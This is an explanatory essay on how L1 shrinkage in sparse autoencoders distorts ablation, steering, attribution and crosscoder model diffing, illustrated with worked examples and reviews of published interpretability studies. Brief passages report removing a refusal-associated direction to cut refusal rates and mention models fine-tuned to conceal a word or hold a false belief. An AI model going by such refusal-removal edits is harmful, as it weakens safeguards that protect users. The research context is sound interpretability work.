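|---|---|---|
| True coefficient $a$ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Feature activation $f$ | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Response slope $g$ | 3 | 1 |
| True effect of removal, $ga$ | 3 | 2.5 |
| Measured effect of zero-ablation, $gf$ | 1.8 | 2.1 |

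A contributes more to the output, but zero-ablation ranks B first because it leaves out 40% of A's effect and only 16% of B's. In general, the order reverses when the more important feature has the steeper slope and its lead is smaller than $s$ times the difference in slopes. Here the lead is 0.5, below the limit of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Comparisons between two models can be wrong for a similar reason if their autoencoders shrink activations by different amounts.

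Amplification has the same problem. Clamping A to 1.2, twice its activation, raises its true coefficient to 1.6 instead of 2, so the output rises by 1.8 instead of 3. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) multiplies feature activations in a model of biological cells by 2 and by 5. If those multipliers were applied to A and B, the true coefficient of A would grow by factors of 1.6 and 3.4, and that of B by factors of 1.84 and 4.36, so the same multiplier would amplify A less than B.

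A single multiplier cannot exactly remove every feature. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), which aims to make models forget selected knowledge, subtracts $\alpha f d$ for each chosen feature, where $\alpha$ is adjustable. Removing A takes $\alpha = 1.67$, while removing B takes $\alpha = 1.19$. At 1.67, B's coefficient would be $-1$, so the experiment would measure the effect of reversing B as well as removing it.

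### When ablation finds no effect

So far, the output has changed in proportion to the coefficient. Suppose instead that a behaviour stops only when A's coefficient drops below 0.3. Removing A completely would stop it. But zero-ablation only lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.4, so the behaviour continues and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not need A.

Clamping the activation to $-0.2$ would reveal the effect, because the true coefficient would then be 0.2, which is below the threshold. Shrinkage alone can never require a clamp below $-s$, since clamping to $-s$ already removes the feature completely. This gives a rough test for published experiments in which zeroing a feature failed and negative values worked.

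The result can also depend on which other features are active. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, the shortfall was 0.4 when one feature was active alone and 0.267 when both were active. With the same threshold of 0.3, zero-ablation would stop the behaviour only when both were active, while removing the feature completely would stop it in both cases.

Running the encoder again after the edit does not reveal the problem, although Che and Li use this check to verify that an intervention has reached its target value. For perpendicular features, the L1 encoder subtracts 0.4 from every coefficient, so it converts the 0.4 left after ablation into an activation of exactly zero, and the ablation appears complete. Likewise, after a clamp to 1.2, the encoder converts the true coefficient of 1.6 into 1.2.

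One of Che and Li's experiments gives another reason not to treat the encoder as the standard. They patched 147 features together in Pythia-70m to change whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Adding the requested changes along the decoder directions reproduced 95% of the natural difference between singular and plural sentences. A second method adjusted the activation vector until the encoder returned the requested values almost exactly, but it reproduced only 80%. They point out that the later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output.

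A feature can also be present when its activation is zero, in which case ablating it changes nothing. The L1 penalty causes this by setting every true coefficient up to $\lambda/2$ to zero. Edits proportional to $f$ also fail in this case. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a paper on suppressing personal information, notes that its intervention vanishes on tokens where the chosen feature is inactive. Shrinkage is only one possible cause of zero activations. In a synthetic model, Bal found that some features never activated the autoencoder direction that closely matched them. This happened for 2 of 22 such features in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. For some pairs of features that point in opposite directions, ablation had exactly zero effect, while steering along the same direction worked well. Bal attributes these failures to the opposite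 directions and to competition among features in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

### Discarding the reconstruction error

Some interventions give the model the edited reconstruction without adding the error back. The chosen feature then has a coefficient of exactly zero after ablation, or exactly $c$ after clamping. But the model also loses the part of every other active feature that shrinkage removed from the reconstruction, along with anything else the autoencoder failed to capture.

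The measured effect depends on the baseline. In the example, the output on the original activation is $3 + 2.5 = 5.5$. Ablating A and discarding the error leaves only B's activation of 2.1, so the output falls by 3.4. Ablating B in the same way leaves A's activation of 0.6 and an output of 1.8, so the output falls by 3.7. Both effects are too large, and the features are again in the wrong order, because each measurement includes the output lost to shrinkage of the other feature.

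Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing the edited reconstruction with the intact reconstruction. The baseline output is then $1.8 + 2.1 = 3.9$, and the two effects are 1.8 and 2.1, the same as when the error is kept. If the response is linear, this baseline removes the damage to other features from the measured effects, but the effects are still underestimated.

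The two designs can give different results when the response has a threshold. With the intact reconstruction as the baseline, ablation lowers A from 0.6 to 0, which stops the behaviour that requires a coefficient of at least 0.3. But if the behaviour required at least 0.7, it would already be off in the baseline, and ablation would again show no effect.

### Results that survive, and projection

Shrinkage does not change the sign of a linear effect. Since $f$ is positive whenever the feature is active, $gf$ has the same sign as $ga$. Shrinkage also does not affect comparisons that add the same amount of each feature. Adding one unit of A raises the output by 3 and adding one unit of B raises it by 1, whatever their activations. These comparisons measure slopes, but they do not show how much each feature contributed to a particular output, because a feature with a steep slope may contribute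 little if it is only weakly active.

When directions overlap, some activations are too high, and ablation then overestimates the feature's effect. In the earlier example with three overlapping directions, the middle feature had a true coefficient of 1 but an activation of 1.286, so subtracting the activation leaves a coefficient of $-0.286$. In the variant where that feature was absent, its activation was still 0.286, so ablating it could change the output and make it look as if the feature contributed.

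Researchers can bypass $f$ by projecting out the whole direction:

$$x' = x - \big(d \cdot (x - b)\big)\,d$$

When features are perpendicular, projecting out $d$ removes all of $a$, including the shortfall. In the threshold example, it would correctly stop the behaviour. But projection also removes part of every feature whose direction overlaps with $d$. Suppose the target feature is absent and another feature, whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with $d$, is active at strength 2. Zero-ablation correctly changes nothing, but projection removes one unit along $d$, which reduces the other feature's component along its own direction from 2 to 1.5. If projection has a much larger effect than zero-ablation, the difference could come from the shortfall, from overlapping features or from both.

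Projecting out a direction at one layer may also not be enough, because later layers can write the same information back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected one direction out at all 80 layers of a model, which reduced unwanted responses of one type from 21 to 9 in 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 in another 50. Projecting out a random direction barely changed the number. Che and Li found that setting the projection onto a refusal-associated direction to zero at one layer and token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points. They did not use a sparse autoencoder for this direction, so shrinkage cannot explain the weak effect of the smaller intervention.

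### Estimating the slope by regression

Researchers can also estimate $g$ without intervening, by regressing a model output on the feature's activation over many inputs. Here it matters whether shrinkage subtracts a constant or multiplies by one. If the output is $y = ga$ and $f = a - s$ on every input in the sample, then

$$y = gf + gs$$

The slope is correct, and the shortfall appears only in the intercept. Including inputs on which the feature is absent makes the line too steep, because both $f$ and $y$ are zero there. If A were always either off or on at strength 1, the regression would give a slope of $3/0.6 = 5$ instead of 3.

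With proportional shrinkage, $f = wa$ for some $w$ below 1, and the estimated slope is $g/w$ whether or not the sample includes inactive inputs. Multiplying this slope by $f$ gives the true effect $ga$, because the errors in the slope and the activation cancel. Zero-ablation still gives only $gf$. A regression that predicts a larger effect than ablation produces may therefore be a sign of proportional shrinkage, but the same gap would also be expected if the feature occurs together with others that affect the output.

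Regression dilution is an exception, even though it also multiplies activations by a number below 1. In that case $f = w(a + u)$, where $u$ is interference from other features. If $u$ is unrelated to the output, a regression through the origin has the slope

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[yf]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]} = \frac{g\,w\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{w^2\left(\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[u^2]\right)} = g$$

because training chooses $w = \mathbb{E}[a^2]/(\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[u^2])$. The interference flattens the line by exactly as much as the smaller activations steepen it. The regression finds the correct slope although the activations are too low when the feature is present.

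### Attribution and the error term

Running a separate ablation for each of thousands of features is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients. They multiply a feature's activation by the gradient of the output along its direction. If the response is linear, the gradient is $g$ and the attribution is $gf$, the same underestimate as in zero-ablation. (Whether this is the right quantity to estimate is a separate issue, since *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that a probe misses it entirely when the ablation edits only token positions that the probe does not use.)

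If the researcher also computes an attribution for the reconstruction error, nothing disappears from the total:

$$\sum_i g_i a_i = \sum_i g_i f_i + \sum_i g_i s_i$$

The right-hand sum is the part of the error's attribution that comes from shrinkage. A and B receive attributions of 1.8 and 2.1, and the error receives the remaining 1.6, or 29% of the total. Of that 1.6, 1.2 belongs to A, but the error's attribution does not show where it came from. A large attribution to the error could equally come from concepts that the autoencoder never learned.

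Circuit tracing applies this method to whole networks. Researchers draw a graph of the features that influence one another and the output, usually with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes replacing one part of each layer with a transcoder plus an error term specific to the input. With some of the model's other quantities fixed, the effects between nodes become linear, and a gradient gives them exactly for the activations in the graph, but those activations may be too low. The procedure then keeps the most influential features and prunes the graph until it retains 80% of their influence. If transcoder training shrinks the activations, weak features are the most likely to drop out of the graph, while part of their influence remains in the error terms.

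*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) includes a correction for shrinkage. Like Wright and Sharkey, it retrains the decoder without the L1 penalty, but it also trains a scaling of the activations. Scaling cannot correct a constant shortfall at every activation strength. A factor of 1.67 raises A's activation from 0.6 to its true coefficient of 1, but if the true coefficient were 2, the same factor would raise its activation from 1.6 to 2.67.

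Researchers who trace circuits usually test them by intervening, often with large changes to feature activations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) adds the directions of a group of features, trying coefficients from 1 to 30 to strengthen the group and from $-30$ to $-1$ to weaken it, then chooses the values that work best. Choosing coefficients this way makes them independent of any shortfall in the measured activations, but it cannot establish how much the features contribute at their natural strength. Che and Li found a large difference between the effects of strong steering and natural activation in Gemma 2 2B. Strongly steering a feature associated with unfamiliar people and things could raise the rate at which the model declined to answer by 46 percentage points. Setting the feature to a high but natural value raised the rate by only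 1.5 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

### When zeroing a feature was too weak

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report a zero-ablation that failed. They tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Google's gemma-2b-it, using an autoencoder they had trained with techniques similar to those of Templeton and colleagues. One feature responded to text about evolution and adaptation, and its maximum activation on a set of biology questions was 10.88. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a question about bacteria in bats, which was still correct with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they clamped the feature to between $-10$ and $-15$. At about $-18$ to $-20$, the model gave a wrong answer with similarly high probability.

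Shrinkage would cause a failure of this kind, but it can't easily explain why the clamps had to be so large. A clamp only has to reach $-s$ to complete the removal, so if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the shortfall would have to be at least about 10, nearly as large as the highest activation on the dataset. The negative values probably did something beyond removing the feature. When Farrell and colleagues kept the encoder's choice of tokens but pushed the activation along random directions, they removed about as much knowledge from this model as they did with the real directions. Large clamps may therefore have worked by disrupting the model's computation.

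Farrell and colleagues found that random directions worked much less well on the newer gemma-2-2b-it. The autoencoders for that model came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their size. The researchers used negative clamps there too, so the practice is not specific to autoencoders with L1 shrinkage. But they compared zero with negative values in detail for only one feature and one question, on the older model.

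A comparison by Hoang and colleagues fits the shrinkage explanation better. They used standard ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka (a variant of TopK) autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each, they found the features that were active on nearly all examples of a task, set them to zero together and kept the reconstruction error. The model had answered every test example correctly before the ablation.

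| Task | ReLU: accuracy (features removed) | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from an earlier sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Giving the label for a set of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying rules about invented categories | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Ablation had the weakest effect with the ReLU autoencoder on all four tasks, even though it usually removed more features. We would expect this if the L1 penalty left part of each feature in the reconstruction error. But the three autoencoders learned different features, so Hoang and colleagues did not remove the same information each time. The ReLU autoencoder may have divided that information among more features, some of which were active on too few examples to be selected. Ablation would then understate the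 information's importance, because the unselected features would still carry part of it. Re-estimating the ReLU activations without the penalty and repeating the ablation would distinguish between the two explanations.

Shrinkage is a less plausible explanation for the results in *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026). The paper had GPT-2, a small model, complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, and measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names. The average difference was about 3.7. Setting a feature for one name to zero lowered it by 0.67 on sentences where that name was correct. Ablating 15 such features together still left the model correct on 98% of the sentences. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways.

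The autoencoder had an L1 penalty, but its reconstructions explained 99.8% of the variance. Shrinkage can therefore have removed little of any feature's strength, unless the shortfalls of overlapping features largely cancelled. The ablation of 15 features is also weaker evidence for redundancy than it seems. The ten most selective features each responded mainly to a different name, so most of the 15 were probably inactive or weak on any one sentence. The model could lose the relevant feature's contribution and still prefer the correct name by a wide margin.

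Removals can have small effects even when they are complete. For Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li calculated a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. They could set the projection onto this direction exactly, without an encoder. Installing the value for unfamiliar subjects reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing that value eliminated only 7% of the difference. They suggest that later components may compensate for the removal.

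### The clinical-triage study

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions on a model's activations could correct medical errors. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. The model detected 65 hazards and missed 79. A simple linear classifier trained on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so the information was present in the model.

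Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then clamped the top 20 to either one or two times their average activation on the cases the model had correctly classified as hazardous. Neither level corrected any of the 79 errors or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections. Clamping random features also changed nothing. They suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention, but they did not test this.

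Shrinkage would have made the doses too low, since they were multiples of observed activations. We can't calculate how much too low from the published settings, because Basu and colleagues do not specify whether their loss adds or averages the squared errors over the activation's 3,584 dimensions. With their penalty coefficient of 0.005, the predicted shortfall for an isolated feature is 0.0025 if the loss adds the errors and about 9 if it averages them. Even if they had specified this, the formula would be a poor guide, because it assumes an isolated feature and an average of 1,455 features were active per token.

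The higher dose, twice the observed average, falls below the true average only if the features lost more than half of their strength, which limits what shrinkage can explain. Shrinkage also cannot easily explain the complete absence of changes. Basu and colleagues describe passing the edited activations through the decoder but do not mention adding the reconstruction error back. If they discarded the error, the intervention removed the strength missing from the reconstruction of every active feature, including in the random control. Stronger shrinkage should then have caused more disruption.

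Basu and colleagues describe their result as zero change in any model output, but do not give the size of the change in the activation vector or in the next-token probabilities. An intervention that never reached the model would produce the same result. The random control in *From Behavior to Mechanism* addresses this possibility because it changed the text of 42 of 50 responses in one test and 44 of 50 in the other, though it did not affect the behaviour of interest.

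The doses may also have been small for reasons unrelated to shrinkage. Basu and colleagues averaged activations within each case before comparing cases, so the clamping value probably included the many tokens on which a feature was inactive. A feature with an activation of 5 on one token in ten and 0 on the other nine would average 0.5, and clamping it to that value would raise it slightly on nine tokens and lower it sharply on the tenth. They also selected features that distinguished hazardous from harmless cases, so those features may already have been active in the hazardous cases that the model missed.

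The quality of the autoencoder is another concern. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature, and acknowledge that training on more text might isolate hazard features better. They also steered the model along the difference between its average activations on detected and missed hazards. This corrected 5 errors and disrupted 5 correct detections at a strength of 1, and corrected 19 and disrupted 4 at a strength of 10. They did not try comparably large increases for the autoencoder's features.

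## How shrinkage misled comparisons between two models

In at least one case, researchers have identified shrinkage from the L1 penalty as one of two causes of a false conclusion. A comparison of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but about two-thirds of them were also present in the original. A regression without the penalty revealed the mistake and changed which features appeared to cause the chat model's behaviour.

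### Crosscoders and the relative norm difference

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives the base model. They then fine-tune it on much less data, for example to answer questions in a chat. To find what fine-tuning changes inside a model, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activation vectors of both models on the same text. It computes a single set of feature activations $f_i$ from the two vectors together, but each feature has two directions, one for each model:

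$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

The directions can have any length. If the base model does not use a feature, a base direction would only add error, so training should reduce its length to zero. The loss adds the squared errors of both models and a penalty on the summed lengths:

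$$\|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

The sum is deliberate. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that it encourages features to belong to only one model, whereas a penalty on the joint length of the two directions, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, does not produce exclusive features.

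Researchers then classify each feature by its relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2, \|d^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has length zero. A common rule calls a feature "chat-only" if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a million features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand belonged to each model alone, and the rest were mostly shared. They took the exclusive features as signs of what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, although most had no obvious meaning.

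### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

A base direction of length zero does not prove that the base model lacks the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce one anyway. (The paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.)

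Complete shrinkage is the soft-thresholding of a single feature, applied to each model separately. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it occurs, that no other feature overlaps with it, and that $\lambda$ is 0.8. The penalty lowers the feature's contribution to each reconstruction by 0.4, leaving 0.6 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. $\Delta$ is therefore 1, but the true strengths would give 0.8, which is well outside the chat-only range. A penalty on the joint length would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, to 0.63 and 0.25, and $\Delta$ would remain 0.8.

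The other artifact is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). When a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, whose two directions each have length 1, at a penalty of $\lambda f(1 + 1)$. It can also use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together, at a penalty of $\lambda f + \lambda f$. The reconstructions and the loss are identical, so training does not favour the shared feature. A penalty on the number of active features would favour it, because the pair uses two features where one is enough.

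If the two models use a concept on partly different inputs, the clearest description has three features: a shared one, a chat-only one and a base-only one. But the L1 loss is no higher with only two features, and the "chat-only" feature then also fires on inputs where the base model uses the concept. Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. In 109 pairs, the chat direction of a chat-only feature and the base direction of a base-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially.

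Latent decoupling makes the label wrong but doesn't shrink anything, because the base reconstruction contains as much of the concept as it would with a shared feature.

### Latent Scaling

To find mislabelled features, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which builds on Wright and Sharkey's retraining of the decoder. It keeps a feature's activations and its chat direction $d$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of them that best fits a set of target vectors $y$ from one of the models. Over tokens $t$, the least-squares solution is

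$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta f_t\, d - y_t\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\|d\|_2^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

The coefficient is fitted without a penalty, so it can recover a contribution that training set to zero. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. Both coefficients use the same activations, so if $f$ is too low, both rise by the same factor and the ratio is still correct. In the example of complete shrinkage, $f$ is 0.6, the coefficients are $0.4/0.6$ and $1/0.6$, and their ratio is the true 0.4.

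Overlapping features distort the result when the regression targets are the models' activation vectors, the obvious choice, because the regression has only one predictor. Suppose a feature exists only in the chat model, at strength 1, and whenever it is active, another feature that has cosine 0.5 with it is active at strength 2 in both models. Ignoring shrinkage, the other feature adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to both coefficients. The base coefficient becomes 1 instead of 0, and the chat coefficient becomes 2 instead of 1, so the feature looks half as strong in the base model as in the chat model even though the base model doesn't have it. We also can't tell from a high base-to-chat ratio whether the crosscoder missed the concept in the base model or assigned it to other features.

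Minder and colleagues therefore compute two ratios with different targets. For the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is the part of each activation vector that remains after subtracting the contributions of all other features. If the concept is in the base model but missing from its reconstruction, this ratio is high. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, the targets are the two reconstructions, and a high value means that other features already reproduce the concept in the base model. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the simple model gives the following values for three isolated concepts, all with $\Delta = 1$:

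| Concept | Strength in chat model | Strength in base model | Error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the chat model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The separation is less clear for weak features. The penalty also lowers the base-only partner of a decoupled feature by 0.4 and leaves that amount in the base model's error. At strength 4 this hardly matters, but at strength 1 the error ratio would be 0.4, the same as for complete shrinkage.

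Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. The looser limit on the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ makes sense because the reconstructions still contain overlapping features. In the example with cosine 0.5, $\nu^r$ would be 0.5 for a feature that the base model lacks, while $\nu^\varepsilon$ would correctly be 0.

### The results for Gemma 2 2B

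Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. One used an L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that selects the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs.

Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features as false because they had a ratio above 0.6. Only 13 features had both ratios below 0.2, and 982 had both below 0.6. The number that pass the limits of 0.5 and 0.2 must therefore be between 13 and 982, or at most 31% of the chat-only features.

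With BatchTopK, only 134 features had a $\Delta$ of at least 0.9, and one of them was false. To compare equal numbers of features, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$. Of these, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had both below 0.6. So BatchTopK found more chat-specific features, though many had a base direction too long for the chat-only label.

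The L1 result was similar for other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuning | L1: exclusive features (share false) | BatchTopK: exclusive features (share false) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (67%) | 134 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (50%) | 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (58%) | 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 (96%) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reasoning | 59 (98%) | 0 |

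In the last two rows, BatchTopK labelled nothing as exclusive, so it made no false claims, but it may have missed real changes. Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to a smaller L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of Gemma. Many of its 265 chat-only features also showed signs of complete shrinkage or latent decoupling, so the problem was not limited to their own training run.

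### Which features make the base model behave like the chat model

The labels matter because researchers use them to explain the chat model's behaviour. To test these explanations causally, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation vector, added the contributions $f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$ of a chosen set of features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token distribution was from that of the unmodified chat model. If a set of features accounts for the difference between the models, adding its contributions should reduce the divergence.

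They ran the test on 512 conversations. Replacing the contributions of all features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The two crosscoders performed almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the other one but distributed it differently among its features.

For each crosscoder, they then split the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ into an upper and a lower half. With BatchTopK, adding the upper half reduced the early-token divergence by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. But when they ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling, the upper half nearly matched the upper half from BatchTopK on the early tokens. Latent Scaling, which uses a regression without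 the penalty, changed which features a researcher would identify as causes of the chat model's behaviour, even though the features and their activations were the same.

The best features may not explain all of that behaviour. Copying the chat model's activations only at the formatting tokens that separate the speakers worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half. Over whole responses, the crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as their features did.

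### How much of the failure was shrinkage

Minder and colleagues do not report how many of the false features each artifact caused. Their causal test cannot separate the two artifacts either, because the Latent Scaling ranking adds a feature's ranks on both ratios. The arithmetic suggests that latent decoupling distorted the results more. Adding a completely shrunken feature moves the base activation toward the chat model's. In the example, $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, the strength in the chat model. But a decoupled concept of strength 4 is already fully present in the base model, so adding the feature's activation of 3.6 raises it to 7.6. That would push the predictions away from the chat model's, which could explain why the upper half of the L1 features sometimes did worse.

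Latent decoupling can also occur without an L1 penalty. Ordinary BatchTopK favours shared features because they reduce the error in both models. When Minder and colleagues let it select features for each model separately, it produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more chat-specific features. Correcting activation sizes would not have fixed those chat-only labels.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a further reason why exclusive features are hard to interpret, which can apply even to features that are truly exclusive. In their L1 crosscoders, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers reproduced this pattern in synthetic data when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. They argue that when capacity is scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including,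 because a shared feature reduces the error in two models. After they designated about 4% of the features as shared and cut the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its original value, most exclusive features became interpretable.

A feature can be correctly labeled chat-specific even if fine-tuning did not create a new concept. If the base model uses the same direction in other contexts, a feature that fires only in the chat model's new contexts will still have ratios near zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of use.

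Later researchers adopted BatchTopK for crosscoders but found that it misses real differences between models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. In synthetic data, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

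Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) avoided an L1 penalty in *Delta-Crosscoder* because of shrinkage and decoupling. They studied ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating a false claim as true or concealing a word, and found that existing crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, failed to recover the features responsible for the trained behaviours. They think this is because narrow fine-tuning has little effect on the reconstruction error, so features shared by both models take up most of the limited active slots. By adding a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, they were able to find features that could induce or suppress the trained behaviours.

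## Training sparse autoencoders without a penalty on magnitude

Researchers can train an autoencoder so that the penalty never acts on the values it uses for reconstruction, instead of correcting activations after training. Several designs from 2024 do this and largely remove the systematic shortfall. Individual activations can still be wrong, because the encoder computes them in one step and sets weak ones to zero. Google DeepMind's public collections of autoencoders use one of these designs, but some researchers still draw causal conclusions from autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty.

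### Gated autoencoders

A standard encoder uses one number to decide whether a feature is on and how strong it is. The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes a separate number for each purpose:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b) + c_{\text{gate}}, \qquad f = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b) + c_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\pi > 0]$ is a vector with a 1 wherever $\pi$ is positive and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate $\pi$ determines which features are on, and the other factor sets their strength. To save parameters, each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so both parts of the encoder use the same directions.

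The loss has three terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The left-hand term is the usual squared error. The L1 penalty in the middle applies only to the gate. On its own, it would close every gate, and the squared error could not prevent this, because the step from 0 to 1 passes no gradient back to the gate. The right-hand term therefore trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation vector too. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it doesn't change the decoder directions. Otherwise the decoder would also have to fit gate values that the penalty has shrunk. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term train the decoder, reconstruction got worse for the same number of active features.

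For one isolated feature with true coefficient $a$, the gate minimises $(a - \pi)^2 + \lambda\pi$, which gives $\pi = a - \lambda/2$. The magnitude part minimises only the squared error, so it gives $f = a$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the gate value is one half and the activation is 1. The gate value is still too low, but only its sign affects the activation. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the gate stays closed and the activation is zero, so the threshold is now hard instead of soft.

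The relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ stayed close to 1 for Gated autoencoders on the two models where it fell with rising $\lambda$ for L1 autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the neuron activations of the one-layer model, GELU-1L, and on the residual stream and the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers in Pythia-2.8B. Strong features dominate $\gamma$, so this is good evidence about overall shrinkage but weaker evidence about any one faint feature. Gated training takes about 50% more computation per step than standard training at the same width because the decoder runs twice.

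### JumpReLU

Because both parts of a Gated encoder read the same directions, it is equivalent to one linear map followed by a JumpReLU. This function sets every value below a positive threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed the gate and trained a threshold for each feature directly, with a penalty on the number of active features:

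$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

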